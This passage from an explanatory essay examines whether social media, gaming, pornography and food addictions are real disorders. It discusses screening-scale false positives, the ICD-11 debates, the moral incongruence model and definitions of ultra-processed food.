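Even so, the study shows that stable scores with plausible correlations don't establish an addiction, because a questionnaire can produce them, and sort people into addicts and others, when no addiction exists. But it doesn't show that nobody is addicted to social media. Many tea drinkers would score high on an alcohol questionnaire reworded to be about tea, but that wouldn't mean alcoholism doesn't exist. To show that social media addiction is real, researchers need evidence that a questionnaire about friends could not also produce, such as lasting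 impairment caused by the use itself.

### Habit and the word "addiction"

Some social media users also call themselves addicted. Psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 380 American Instagram users, a roughly representative sample with an average age of 44. According to Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025), 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, and 5% agreed substantially. Only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction.

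Two percent of 380 is about eight people, so the true figure could easily be twice as high or half as high. It may also be higher among teenagers. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), the psychologist Natalia Martín-María calls the participants' age the main limitation of the study and recommends repeating it with people aged 12 to 30. Still, the gap between 18% and 2% is so large that people's own use of the word is a poor guide.

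Anderson and Wood suspect that users get the idea partly from the news. They found 4,383 American articles from November 2021 to November 2024 that mentioned "social media addiction", and 50 that mentioned "social media habit". These counts don't show whether reading the phrase changes what users believe.

A second study, with 824 adult users, tested the effect of the label. One group reflected on their addiction to Instagram before answering questions about control and blame, while the other group only answered the questions. The first group felt less in control of their use and blamed both themselves and Instagram more. This is good evidence that the label affects how people feel just after hearing it. It would take a longer study to find out whether the label makes people use Instagram more or makes it harder for them to cut down.

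Anderson and Wood think most excessive social media use is habit. A habit is something a person has done so often in the same situation that the situation now triggers it with little thought. The woman who opens Instagram at nine may do so because she has just sat down on the sofa with her phone beside her, without having looked forward to it. An addicted person craves the activity, feels bad without it, and keeps returning to it despite serious harm.

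Habits and addictions call for different remedies. Removing the trigger may be enough to break a habit, for example by turning off notifications or leaving the phone in another room. Someone with an addiction would go and get the phone. Esther Rincón, a psychologist at San Pablo CEU University, gives the example of a person who scrolls in bed every night. Rincón sees no problem in this unless missing a night makes the person restless or irritable.

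The line between habit and addiction is not always clear. Marc Lewis, the neuroscientist who sees addiction as deep learning, would call addiction a kind of habit. Habits can do harm, since a person can lose an hour of sleep every night to one. Rincón also sees young patients whose digital use goes along with failure at school and serious trouble at home. She says few patients come in complaining of Instagram addiction, and most come about other problems, such as anxiety or depression.

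### Why screening scales flag so many people

Even a fairly accurate questionnaire will mostly flag healthy people if the disorder is rare. Suppose that 1% of people have a social media disorder. A scale has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of those with the disorder, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it correctly clears 90% of those without it. Among 1,000 people, the results would be:

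| | Have the disorder | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Cleared | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The scale flags 108 of every 1,000 people, or 10.8%, which is almost 11 times the true rate. Only 9 of those 108, or 1 in 12, have the disorder. The scale flags 90% of people with the disorder and only 10% of people without it, but there are so many more people without it that they make up most of those flagged.

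Specificity therefore matters most in surveys of the general public. If it rose to 99%, the scale would flag about 19 people, and nearly half of them would have the disorder. A positive result on the same scale is also more reliable in a clinic. If 30% of patients had the disorder, about four in five of those flagged would have it, even with 90% specificity.

According to WHO's *Teens, screens and mental health* (2024), the share of adolescents with problematic social media use in a large international survey rose from 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2022. The 2022 figure is close to the 10.8% in the example, but the survey's scale must have a specificity above 90%, because a scale with 90% specificity would have flagged about 10% of adolescents in 2018 even if none had a problem. Most of the 7% could still have been false alarms if the disorder was rare enough, but a constant rate of false alarms can't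 explain the rise. Either more adolescents had a problem in 2022, or healthy ones had begun to answer differently, perhaps because they had heard more talk of addiction.

Most of Anderson and Wood's 2% could also be false positives. Clinicians can use a short questionnaire to decide whom to interview, but it can't replace the interview.

### The dispute over gaming disorder

In November 2016, 26 researchers asked the WHO to drop gaming disorder from the draft of ICD-11. They published their letter as *Scholars’ open debate paper on the World Health Organization ICD-11 Gaming Disorder* (Aarseth, Bean and colleagues, 2017). They accept that some gamers have serious problems but doubt that these amount to a new disorder.

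Much of the signatories' case was that the criteria for gaming addiction didn't distinguish it from normal play. Researchers had borrowed criteria from drugs and gambling, and so counted thinking about games, playing to improve one's mood and lying to parents about playing time as symptoms, though many healthy gamers do all three. The signatories also pointed out that some survey participants give extreme answers as a joke, which inflates estimates of how common the addiction is, and that clinical studies were few and small. They feared that an official diagnosis would stigmatize millions of children, and noted that some countries had already sent young people to "gaming-addiction camps" with military discipline, where there were reports of abuse.

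The journal published ten commentaries, most of which supported the diagnosis. *Functional impairment matters in the screening and diagnosis of gaming disorder* argues that ICD-11 avoids false cases by requiring that gaming has impaired the person's life. According to *Sharpening the focus on gaming disorder*, a patient must also have lacked control over gaming, put it ahead of other interests and kept playing despite the consequences, normally for at least 12 months. A teenager who thinks about games all day but sleeps, studies and sees friends does not qualify.

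This is a good answer to the complaint about borrowed symptoms. Joël Billieux, who led the 2015 critique of overpathologizing, signed both this commentary and the later defense by Rumpf and colleagues, but Adriano Schimmenti, who co-wrote the critique, signed the letter against the diagnosis. An international panel of experts later judged all four ICD-11 criteria valid, but only four of the nine in DSM-5. The answer depends on clinicians and researchers applying the criteria properly. A survey that only asks teenagers whether gaming has caused them problems could still produce many false cases.

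The other main disagreement is about whether gaming is the underlying problem. Aarseth and colleagues suggest that many of these patients are depressed or anxious and play to cope. Rumpf and colleagues reply that some people with depression who drink to cope become dependent on alcohol and need treatment for that as well. They add that the DSM treated drug problems as secondary to other disorders until 1980. The comparison shows that a way of coping can become a disorder, but not that gaming often does. Trials could help settle this by testing whether heavy gaming fades when clinicians treat only the depression.

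Rumpf and colleagues also cite growing demand for services. The number of specialized services for internet-related disorders in Germany quadrupled between 2008 and 2015, and one Hong Kong center had over 60% more cases of excessive gaming in 2016 than in 2015. These figures show that some gamers and their families want help. They are weaker evidence of how common the disorder is, because more people come forward when clinics open and newspapers write about gaming.

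In *A weak scientific basis for gaming disorder* (2018), the critics again accepted that gaming is related to problems in some people's lives, but asked for much stronger evidence before anyone made it a formal disorder. The WHO adopted the diagnosis anyway in 2019. In *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (2025), Musetti, Floros and colleagues report that researchers are still debating whether the diagnosis is valid and whether it applies across cultures.

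*Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions* reports a lack of rigorous long-term studies measuring how stable behavioral addictions are and how much they impair people. It cites one study, *Natural course of behavioral addictions*, that followed people for five years and found that excessive involvement was often temporary. This counts against treating every period of heavy gaming as the start of a chronic illness. Gaming disorder could still be real, since many people also recover from gambling disorder without treatment. But the case for diagnosing a 13-year-old is weaker if the problem usually passes within months, and ICD-11's 12-month requirement helps exclude such cases.

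### Wakefield's harmful dysfunction test

Jerome Wakefield, a professor of social work at New York University, has proposed a general test of what counts as a mental disorder. A condition must harm the person by the standards of their culture, and the harm must come from a dysfunction, meaning that some mental mechanism fails to perform the function it evolved to perform. In an addiction, the mechanisms by which people weigh their desires and control themselves would be failing.

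A professional gamer who can barely resist playing, but who sleeps well and has a happy marriage, may have a dysfunction that causes no harm. A man who gains weight because he sits and plays all weekend, but could stop if he wanted to, is harmed by gaming but has no dysfunction. Neither has a disorder. A girl who spends her evenings online because her parents are fighting may not have one either, even if it makes her feel worse, because she may be responding normally to a bad situation.

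Amendola and colleagues, including Wakefield himself, tried the test on social media in a registered report, a type of study whose plan reviewers approve before the researchers see the results. They used a 2018 survey that asked Swiss pupils aged 11 to 15 nine yes-or-no questions about the past year, and 5,715 pupils gave complete answers. The researchers classed three symptoms as signs of dysfunction: thinking of nothing but social media, feeling bad without it, and trying and failing to cut down. They classed three others as harm: neglecting other activities, arguing with others about social media, and serious conflict with family over it. They left out tolerance, lying about use, and using social media to escape bad feelings.

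They then compared four ways of counting cases:

| Rule | Share of Swiss pupils with a disorder |
|---|---|
| Drug rule: any 2 of 7 symptoms | 33.2% |
| Weaker Wakefield test: 1 dysfunction and 1 harm | 22.2% |
| DSM-5 gaming rule: any 5 of 9 symptoms | 9.0% |
| Stricter Wakefield test: 2 dysfunctions and 2 harms | 4.2% |

A Hungarian sample gave similar figures, from 36.8% under the drug rule to 5.4% under the stricter test. The same pupils' answers can therefore make the problem look very widespread or fairly uncommon, depending on the test used.

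Pupils who met the stricter test scored 0.83 SD higher than the rest on a list of complaints such as headaches, low mood and poor sleep, after adjustment for age, family wealth and other background factors. For the weaker test, the gap was 0.52 SD. These comparisons don't show whether social media caused the complaints.

The results support strict thresholds in general more than they support Wakefield's theory. If the kind of symptom matters, pupils who pass his test but not the gaming rule should be worse off than those who meet only the gaming rule, but they weren't. With the stricter test, the researchers found no significant health differences between the two groups, although one group had only 27 pupils. With the weaker test, the Swiss pupils who met only the gaming rule had somewhat more complaints, though this difference did not hold up in Hungary. Perhaps both rules simply identify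 the pupils with the most symptoms. Amendola and colleagues acknowledge that their test may miss milder but genuine cases. A commenter whose remarks were published with Jones (2025), in *Applying Harmful Dysfunction Analysis to social media usage in adolescents*, had asked them to say only that it "might" eliminate false diagnoses, since they had no clinical evidence.

The questions also measured both halves of the test only roughly. A serious conflict over social media may reflect strict parents as much as a troubled child. Failing to cut down may not reveal a dysfunction, because a teenager whose friends arrange everything online has good reason to go back. Amendola and colleagues add that features such as endless scrolling and notifications can prolong use whether or not the user has a disorder. A girl with normal self-control could lose sleep every night to an app that is very good at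 holding attention. The app would be harming her, but she would not have an addiction by Wakefield's definition.

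## Is there such a thing as pornography addiction?

Many people who use pornography believe that using it is wrong, which is less common with gambling or gaming. Someone may say "I'm addicted to porn" because they can't stop, or because they are ashamed that they haven't stopped. Researchers therefore distinguish between frequent use, problematic use (poorly controlled use that damages a person's life), and feeling addicted.

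In the United States, 47% of men and 16% of women use pornography at least monthly, according to *The Pornography “Rebooting” Experience*. Many people use it frequently without problems. García-Barba, Castro-Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual and Clinical Profile in Spanish-Speaking Individuals with Problematic Engagement*, cite research linking depression, low self-esteem and a tendency to boredom to problematic frequent use but not to frequent use alone.

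Problematic pornography use and feeling addicted to it overlap only partly. *Symptom-based and self-identified pornography involvement* (Széll, Pócs and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a 2018 online survey of Hungarian adults, who answered ten yes-or-no questions adapted from the DSM-5 drug criteria and then said whether they considered themselves addicted to pornography.

| | Felt addicted | Did not feel addicted | Total |
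|---|---|---|---|
| Four or more symptoms | 152 | 267 | 419 |
| Three or fewer symptoms | 118 | 8,163 | 8,281 |
| Total | 270 | 8,430 | 8,700 |

Nearly two-thirds of the people with four or more symptoms did not feel addicted, and 44% of those who felt addicted had three symptoms or fewer. Of the 53 people who watched pornography at least five times a day, only 38% called themselves addicted. Some of the mismatch comes from the four-symptom cutoff, since a person with three symptoms could reasonably feel addicted.

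### Why ICD-11 calls it an impulse control disorder

The previous edition of the WHO's manual had a category called "excessive sexual drive". It mentioned "nymphomania" and "satyriasis" but did not describe the symptoms, as the sex researcher Peer Briken explains in *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11*. The American Psychiatric Association considered adding "hypersexual disorder" to DSM-5 but dropped the idea for lack of evidence, according to *Neurobiological Pathways Linking Compulsive Sexual Behavior Disorder and Psychiatric Comorbidities*.

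Pornography use is one form that compulsive sexual behavior disorder, the ICD-11 diagnosis, can take. People with the disorder repeatedly fail to control intense sexual impulses, typically for six months or more, and suffer marked distress or significant impairment as a result. They must also do at least one of the following: neglect their health or other interests for sex, fail many times to cut down, continue despite consequences such as breakups, or continue despite getting little satisfaction from it.

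The WHO's Geoffrey Reed told the South China Morning Post that there was not yet enough evidence to treat the process in compulsive sexual behaviour disorder as equivalent to what happens with alcohol or heroin. By calling it an impulse control disorder, the WHO claims only that some people repeatedly fail to resist a sexual urge. The symptoms don't explain this classification, since ICD-11 lists gaming disorder among the addictions on much the same criteria.

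ICD-11 also rules out a diagnosis based only on distress that is "entirely related to moral judgments and disapproval," according to the copy of the text on World Of Taxonomy. But a man who is ashamed of his pornography use can still have the disorder if he also neglects his children for it.

### The moral incongruence model

The psychologist Joshua Grubbs and colleagues have proposed that people come to feel addicted to pornography in two ways. Huţul, Huţul and colleagues (2026), in *Impulsivity and Emotional Dysregulation in Distress and Self-Perceived Pornography Addiction*, call these the dysregulation and moral incongruence pathways. In the first, someone who is impulsive or copes badly with emotions loses control of their use and suffers as a result. In the second, someone uses pornography while disapproving of it, and the conflict causes distress that they interpret as addiction. One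 person can be on both pathways.

There is evidence for each. Among 1,620 Romanians, Huţul and colleagues found that impulsivity and trouble regulating emotions were related to both distress and feeling addicted. *Self-reported Addiction to Pornography in a Nationally Representative Sample* (Grubbs, Kraus and Perry, 2019) found that people were more likely to report an addiction if they used more pornography and if their use conflicted with their morals. *Addiction or Transgression?* (Grubbs, Lee and colleagues, 2020) found that religious people used less pornography, but that their use was more closely tied to feeling addicted.

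Researchers disagree about how much the amount of pornography use matters. Grubbs, Wilt and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Disapproval and Perceived Addiction to Internet Pornography*, followed two samples over time. The correlations between use and perceived addiction were 0.13 and 0.11, and neither was clearly different from zero. A correlation of 0.13 would mean that use accounts for less than 2% of the variation in perceived addiction. Moral scruples were strongly related to perceived addiction.

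The Hungarian results are almost the reverse. Each step up a seven-point scale of how often people watched pornography roughly doubled the odds of feeling addicted, after adjustment for symptoms and other factors, while religiosity made no difference. But the survey asked how far people followed religious norms, not whether they disapproved of pornography, and the average answer was 2 out of 10. With so few devout participants, it was poorly suited to detecting an effect of religious guilt. It is still good evidence that people who feel addicted are often responding to how much they watch.

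In *A global investigation of the Moral Incongruence Model of Pornography Use* (2026), Bőthe, Michaud and colleagues concluded that both pathways operate across cultures, genders and religions. The direction of cause is less certain, because disapproval may make people feel out of control, but feeling out of control may also lead them to disapprove. Grubbs and Kraus reported that pornography use, self-reported compulsivity and disapproval changed together over a year in a sample that began with 850 people.

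### Two men with the same habit

Suppose two men each watch pornography for half an hour on three nights a week. Both sleep well and do their jobs. One isn't bothered by his viewing, but the other believes it is a sin. Every week he promises God that he will stop, and he breaks the promise within days.

On a symptom checklist, the second man may report craving, failed attempts to cut down and continued use despite distress. The first man has never tried to stop, so he can't report having failed. Disapproval can therefore add symptoms even when use is the same. This may be why more religious Hungarians were somewhat more likely to report at least four symptoms, although religiosity did not predict feeling addicted.

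Under ICD-11, the second man has no disorder if his distress is entirely moral. Nick Heather, who defines addiction by broken resolutions, might well say that the man is addicted. Heather's view is somewhat persuasive here, since the man sincerely wants to stop and doesn't. It would help to know whether he could stop for a month if someone paid him to, as many drug users can.

The case is harder if his wife shares his beliefs and leaves him over the pornography. He has lost his marriage, which is more than distress, but the first man would not have lost his marriage over the same behavior. The ICD-11 rule doesn't settle this case, and a clinician would have to judge how much control he had.

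Real people show a similar contrast. Hotchkiss (2021), in *The Relationship Between Sexual Compulsivity, Emotional and Spiritual Distress*, studied 350 religious and 114 non-religious adults who had sought an online assessment for pornography addiction. The non-religious adults spent more time watching pornography, but the religious adults scored higher on a scale of sexual compulsivity. People worried enough to seek an assessment don't represent ordinary users.

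### Brain responses to sexual images

In 2015 the neuroscientist Nicole Prause and colleagues used scalp electrodes to record people's brain activity while they looked at sexual images. Those who reported trouble controlling their pornography use had a weaker response than other people. Drug users usually respond more strongly to pictures of their drug, so Prause's team considered the result inconsistent with addiction.

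Other laboratories have found stronger responses. *Investigating mood-modification, withdrawal, and sensitization in compulsive sexual behaviour* (Sassover, Kushnir and Weinstein, 2024) summarizes two of these studies. The psychiatrist Valerie Voon and colleagues reported that people with problematic use wanted sexual material more but did not like it correspondingly more. Mateusz Gola and colleagues found that people with compulsive sexual behavior had heightened expectations when they saw a cue for an erotic picture, but rated the pictures no higher than other people did.

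If Prause's result holds up, it is evidence against the idea that sexual images have come to affect problem users unusually strongly. It would not rule out addiction, because people who have seen thousands of such images may have become used to them. Voon's and Gola's results, if they hold up, fit the theory of incentive salience, in which cues trigger "wanting" that can occur without liking. But a strong sex drive or a keen interest could also make someone respond to a cue. A better test would compare problem users with people who watch just as much pornography without problems.

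Both results could also be true, since a cue that signals a picture is coming is different from the picture itself. That makes the addiction theory harder to test, unless its supporters say beforehand which response should be stronger and which weaker.

### Tests of tolerance and withdrawal

Users often describe something like tolerance. In *Clarifying and extending our understanding of problematic pornography use*, a 25-year-old man said he now looked at things he would once have found disgusting. Tolerance could explain this, but so could boredom with familiar material.

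Sassover and colleagues looked for tolerance by showing 92 people, mostly men, three one-minute clips that became steadily more explicit. They used a questionnaire to class 44 of the participants as sexually compulsive. This group wanted pornography more than the others did (59 against 49 on a 100-point scale). If the group had developed tolerance, its members should have liked the clips less than the others did, but their liking ratings were slightly higher (46 against 41), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

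In another of their experiments, 43 men watched a comedy routine, a report on a nature resort and an interview with relatives of people killed or hurt in a terror attack. After the interview, craving in the compulsive group fell from 52 to 38 on a scale from 12 to 84, whereas bad moods tend to increase craving for drugs. But an interview with grieving relatives may reduce people's interest in sex in a way that an ordinary lonely evening does not.

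The researchers looked for withdrawal by asking men to abstain from all sexual activity for ten days, and analyzed the 30 who reported doing so. They measured symptoms such as poor sleep, tension and low mood on a scale from 20 to 100.

| Day | Compulsive group (14 men) | Other men (16) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 64 | 41 |
| 3 | 54 | 38 |
| 7 | 41 | 34 |
| 10 | 33 | 40 |

Withdrawal from a drug usually makes people feel worse at first, but these men felt better, and depression, anxiety and stress fell sharply in the compulsive group. The study had no group of compulsive men who carried on as usual, so the improvement may have come from joining a study, from pride in abstaining, or from having signed up when they felt worse than usual. The researchers may also have missed brief withdrawal in the first two days. Still, the results don't support the claim that quitting makes people ill.

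A 2025 diary study tested a different idea, that pleasure is followed by an opposite reaction, or "opponent process", which pushes mood below its usual level before fading. Henry, Pedersen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Opponent Process Dynamics in Pornography Use and Masturbation*, modeled each feeling as

w(t) = a·e^(−bt) + c

where w is the person's rating, t is the time since the episode, c is the usual level, a is the jump or drop just afterwards, and b is how fast it fades. Suppose a man's mood is usually 5 out of 10 and drops by 2 points, and b is 0.35 per hour. His mood is 3 right after the episode, about 4 two hours later and about 4.5 after four hours.

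Twenty-two participants rated their feelings five times a day for four weeks, when prompted by their phones. Mood fell after pornography use or masturbation only in the ten people who disapproved more strongly of pornography. Among the other 12, the evidence favored no change. The two groups had similar average scores on a scale of problematic use, so the comparison is fairly close to the example of the two men. However, the disapproving group watched for less time (26 minutes on average, against 62). If pleasure automatically caused the drop, mood should have fallen in both groups.

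Difficulty thinking rose in both groups, which moral conflict doesn't easily explain. Tiredness might explain it, since the triggers participants mentioned most often had to do with sleep, such as going to bed or lying awake. Most participants came from r/pornfree, an online forum for people trying to give up pornography, and may have expected to feel foggy. They also answered fewer than a third of the prompts. The study is too small to settle much, but it suggests that studies of how pornography affects mood should also measure disapproval.

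### Why estimates of prevalence vary

Henry and colleagues cite the International Sex Survey's estimate that between 3.2% and 16.6% of people in 42 countries have problematic pornography use. *Displacing Problems* cites an estimate of 0.58% of men and 0.43% of women. The 16.6% figure is almost 30 times the 0.58% estimate for men.

Whether someone counts as a problem user can depend on the cutoff. *Arabic Validation of the Problematic Pornography Consumption Scale* (Helal, Marey and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used scale with 18 questions, each scored from 1 to 7. A total of 76 or more suggests a problem, which takes an average answer of about 4.2. A six-question version has a cutoff of 20, or an average of about 3.3. Someone who answers 3 to half the questions and 4 to the other half scores 63 on the long version and 21 on the short one, so they count as a problem user only on the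 short version.

Estimates also differ between countries, partly because of stigma. In Egypt, where possessing pornography can lead to prison, some people will hide their use, while others may report more distress over less use. False positives can also inflate the estimates, as they can with social media scales.

### The case for a real disorder

Clinicians can accept most of the criticisms above and still hold that some people have lost control of their sexual behavior. García-Barba and colleagues assessed 120 people who had asked for help controlling their sexual impulses online. Each had three sessions with a therapist, and the researchers excluded people whose behavior might be due to another condition, such as bipolar disorder or Parkinson's disease. In the sample, 56% were atheists or agnostics and only 16% were practicing believers. Religious guilt is therefore unlikely to explain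 most of these cases, although people can also disapprove of pornography for secular reasons.

There is also evidence that people can lose control of their sexual behavior for physical reasons. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease can cause compulsive sexual behavior. ICD-11 excludes such cases from the diagnosis, and they don't show that pornography has a similar effect on the brain, but they make it hard to argue that compulsive sexual behavior is always just guilt.

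Clinicians do not agree on where the disorder begins. García-Barba and colleagues put people in their clinical group if they met at least one of four proposed definitions. About 77% of the group met an older definition of sex addiction and 61% met the ICD-11 criteria, but only 14.5% met all four.

Whether the problem is called an addiction or an impulse control disorder may matter less to a patient than whether it comes mainly from losing control of the viewing or from believing that the viewing is wrong. A man who still watches pornography at work after losing a job over it needs help to stop. A man who watches once a week, each time breaking a promise not to, may want that help too, but a therapist who treats only his viewing could miss the moral conflict that is causing most of his distress.

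## Can people be addicted to food?

Researchers who believe in food addiction think that some people lose control over particular foods, such as cookies, chips and pizza, much as others lose control over alcohol. In 2021 a group of them asked the WHO to add the harmful use of foods to ICD-11. *Toward consensus* (Unwin, Giaever and colleagues, 2025) reports that the WHO's scientific advisers refused, partly because they feared that calling foods addictive would cause confusion in clinics and public policy.

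Many critics accept that some people eat compulsively, but they doubt that food causes this the way a drug would, or that a new diagnosis would add much to existing ones such as binge eating disorder.

### How the Yale Food Addiction Scale works

Most of the evidence about people comes from the Yale Food Addiction Scale (YFAS), which the psychologist Ashley Gearhardt and colleagues introduced in 2009 and revised in 2016 to match DSM-5. The current version has 35 statements, which people answer on a scale from 0 (never) to 7 (every day), according to *Questioning the validity of food addiction* (Oliveira, Bestetti and colleagues, 2025).

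One statement is about eating much more of certain foods than planned. Suppose the woman who finishes the package of cookies does so five evenings a week. She answers 6, which means four to six times a week. Each statement has its own cutoff, and if a 6 reaches the cutoff for this one, she has the DSM symptom of using more than intended. If she also reports often trying and failing to cut down, she has two symptoms.

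As with drugs, she must also report distress or impairment. The scale tests for this with two more statements, one of which is "I had significant problems in my life because of food and eating". If she reaches the cutoff on either, she has mild food addiction. With more symptoms it would be moderate or severe, at the same thresholds as for drugs. If she reaches neither, she has no food addiction, even with all 11 symptoms. Researchers often report the number of symptoms separately from the diagnosis, so a high symptom count in a group doesn't necessarily mean that many of its members qualify.

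Gearhardt (2023), in *Social, clinical, and policy implications of ultra-processed food addiction*, reports that the Yale Food Addiction Scale (YFAS) gives consistent results and works well in over 12 languages. But a satirical questionnaire about addiction to friends also gave fairly stable scores. The YFAS also needs construct validity, meaning that it must measure food addiction.

### The case for a diagnosis

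Gearhardt and other supporters of a diagnosis rely on four main premises:

- Many people eat in a way that meets the criteria for addiction. Reviews covering 281 studies from 36 countries put the figure at 14% of adults and 12% of children. The adult figure is similar to those for alcohol (14%) and tobacco (18%).
- Existing diagnoses miss most of these people, since only about 1% of people have an eating disorder that involves bingeing.
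- Certain foods cause the problem, much as cigarettes do. Manufacturers isolate rewarding ingredients, concentrate them, add flavorings and sell a product that delivers them quickly.
- The DSM has accepted other conditions on weaker evidence. Caffeine use disorder became a condition for further study on the basis of nine studies of small clinical samples. Doctors can also diagnose a use disorder for nitrous oxide (laughing gas), although experts disagree about whether it is addictive.

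Supporters also point to GLP-1 receptor agonists, medicines such as semaglutide that imitate a gut hormone and seem to reduce craving for both food and drugs.

The comparison with caffeine is a good argument for listing food addiction as a condition for further study, the least that supporters ask for. It is a weaker argument for a full diagnosis, because the DSM's standard for caffeine may have been too low. Nitrous oxide has no separate entry in DSM-5, and doctors diagnose addiction to it under a catch-all category for other substances. It is also a single chemical, whereas there is no agreement on which foods would count as the substance in food addiction.

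The 281 studies provide less support than their number suggests, because they relied on the YFAS questionnaire or versions of it. If the YFAS measures something other than addiction, the studies all share that flaw.

The 14% could also include many false positives. Suppose the YFAS is as accurate as the social media scale in the earlier example, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and 5% of people have food addiction. Among 1,000 people, it would flag 45 of the 50 with the disorder and 95 of the 950 without it. About two-thirds of those 140 people, who make up 14% of the total, would be false positives. The scale's real accuracy is unknown, because researchers have no agreed way to identify the true cases. A clinical interview for food addiction now exists and could catch misunderstood questions and careless answers. But it uses the same DSM criteria, so it can't show whether those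 criteria make sense for food.

### Who scores high on the scale

Some people who score high on the Yale Food Addiction Scale (YFAS) eat very little. Oliveira and colleagues cite research in which patients with restrictive anorexia, who starve themselves without bingeing, met the YFAS criteria for food addiction. They also cite a nationally representative survey, using a short version of the scale, in which underweight people reported more symptoms than any other weight group, including people with obesity.

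Oliveira and colleagues don't think the patients with anorexia are answering dishonestly. A patient may feel she has lost control after eating half a sandwich, and may think about food all day because she is starving, so her answers on a questionnaire can look like those of someone who regularly eats a whole cake.

Other questionnaires have a similar problem. In 2009 researchers gave children a questionnaire on symptoms of food addiction. One of the statements the children agreed with most was that they wished they could eat when they had not eaten in a while, which describes ordinary hunger. They were much less likely to report missing activities because of their eating. In another study cited by Oliveira and colleagues, people with more symptoms of food addiction associated their cravings with guilt and loss of control, while those who associated cravings with pleasure had fewer symptoms.

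These findings show that a high score alone can't establish an addiction, though some high scores may still be correct, since a thin person can also lose control over certain foods. Unwin and colleagues, who support the diagnosis, also want better ways to separate true cases from false ones.

Critics also think the scale mostly detects binge eating under a new name. More than half of people with binge eating disorder score positive, according to Gearhardt. But even if all of them did, they would make up only about one in 14 of the people the scale flags. Binge eating disorder therefore can't explain most of the 14% who score positive, though milder bingeing and dieting might. Gearhardt adds that many people who score positive without having the disorder have serious problems with eating and show differences in the brain.

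Dieting is a plausible explanation for addiction-like eating because hungry people think about food more and are more likely to notice it. A woman who has forbidden herself cookies can also report a failed attempt to cut down each time she eats one. Thompson, Jacobs and Wiss (2025) write in *Abstinence-based treatment of comorbid eating disorders and ultra-processed food addiction* that eating disorder specialists came to regard addiction-like eating mainly as a result of dieting and weight loss. Thompson and colleagues disagree because they see people with addiction-like eating who don't binge, restrict their food or purge. Following children from before their first diet would help show whether the symptoms or the dieting came first.

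The answer matters for treatment. If someone is addicted to sweets, giving up sweets may help, but if strict food rules are causing the binges, another rule could make the binges worse. Thompson and colleagues describe a man who stopped bingeing on an abstinence-based food plan and a woman who gave up sugar and flour and relapsed into bulimia. They based both cases loosely on patients they had seen and offer them as illustrations rather than evidence. Researchers have reported good results from several abstinence programs, but randomized trials comparing the approaches are still needed.

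### The missing addictive ingredient

Tobacco contains nicotine and beer contains alcohol, but researchers have not found a chemical that plays the same role in cookies. Gearhardt's leading candidate is the combination of refined carbohydrates and fat, which is rare in nature. These are the calories each provides in 100 grams of four foods:

| Food | From carbohydrates | From fat |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 55 | 1.5 |
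| Salmon | 0 | 73 |
| Almonds | 86 | 449 |
| Chocolate bar | 237 | 266 |

Almonds contain more fat than chocolate, but much of it stays inside cell walls after chewing, so the body absorbs it slowly. Gearhardt thinks the speed of absorption affects how addictive a food is because it does so for drugs. A cigarette delivers nicotine to the brain quickly and is more addictive than a nicotine patch, which releases it slowly.

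Gearhardt also replies that an addictive chemical isn't enough to make a product addictive, since eggplants contain nicotine and nobody gets addicted to them. This is a good reason to study whole products, not only their ingredients. But researchers can say that an eggplant contains too little nicotine to be addictive because they have already shown what nicotine does. They have not yet shown that a particular mix of fat and carbohydrate, eaten at a particular speed, makes people eat compulsively.

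Gearhardt says refined carbohydrates and fats raise dopamine about as much as nicotine and alcohol do, but a 2025 brain-scan study did not find a consistent rise in people who drank a milkshake.

### What counts as ultra-processed food

Most supporters now say that the addictive foods are ultra-processed. Researchers usually define ultra-processed foods with NOVA, a system that sorts foods into four groups. *Paracelsus Weeps* (Klatt, 2026) illustrates the groups with corn. Plain corn is in the first group, and cooking ingredients such as salt are in the second. Most ordinary corn chips are in the third, which combines the first two. Cheesy corn chips with artificial flavoring and a preservative are in the fourth, ultra-processed group.

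Klatt, a nutrition researcher and dietitian, objects that NOVA depends more on additives than on processing. He compares two brands of chickpea pasta with similar nutritional value. Both are made by grinding chickpeas and pressing them into shape, but one contains added pea starch and xanthan gum, so only that brand counts as ultra-processed under NOVA. Unsweetened almond milk can also count as ultra-processed, while Lay's potato chips do not.

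The category of ultra-processed food is also hard to use in research. Many studies of diet and disease ask people how often they eat foods such as corn chips, but not which brand. The researchers then have to guess whether the chips were ultra-processed.

On December 2, 2026, the US government published its first draft definition of ultraprocessed foods. *Trump admin releases first federal definition of ultraprocessed foods* (Zimmerman, 2026) reports that the definition automatically includes foods with certified colors or non-sugar sweeteners. Foods with preservatives or ingredients that change flavor or texture may also count. ABC News' *Trump administration proposes new school lunch rules* (2026) reports exceptions for baby formula and for foods that meet the federal definition of "healthy". Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the definition was only for research, and his department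 said it doesn't determine whether these foods are harmful.

Susan Mayne, a former official at the Food and Drug Administration, thinks the federal definition of ultra-processed foods still covers many foods that may be good for people. The examples in Mayne's *New Federal Definition of Ultra-processed Foods* (2026) include a slightly sweetened yogurt thickened with pectin, a fiber that occurs naturally in citrus fruit. Mayne also objects to applying studies of whole diets to individual products. A federal court had a similar concern when it dismissed a lawsuit in 2026, because a higher risk of disease didn't show that any particular product had made the plaintiff ill (Haynes Boone, *Proposed UPF Definition Inches Forward as a White Paper*, 2026).

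The main difficulty for the addiction debate is that neither definition matches Gearhardt's candidate. The draft automatically counts diet soda as ultra-processed, although it contains almost no carbohydrate or fat. Homemade cookies contain plenty of both, but NOVA doesn't class them as ultra-processed. Gearhardt accepts that homemade cookies may be addictive and that some ultra-processed foods, such as meat substitutes, probably aren't. But factory-made cookies are easier to get, and companies advertise them heavily. Similarly, people could roll their own cigarettes long before the 1880s, but smoking grew more than tenfold after machines began to make them.

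Supporters add that a doctor can diagnose alcohol use disorder without knowing which drinks a patient prefers. A patient with food addiction could likewise name the foods that cause trouble. That may be enough in a clinic, but a government that wants to tax or restrict addictive foods needs to identify them.

### The expert consensus of 2025

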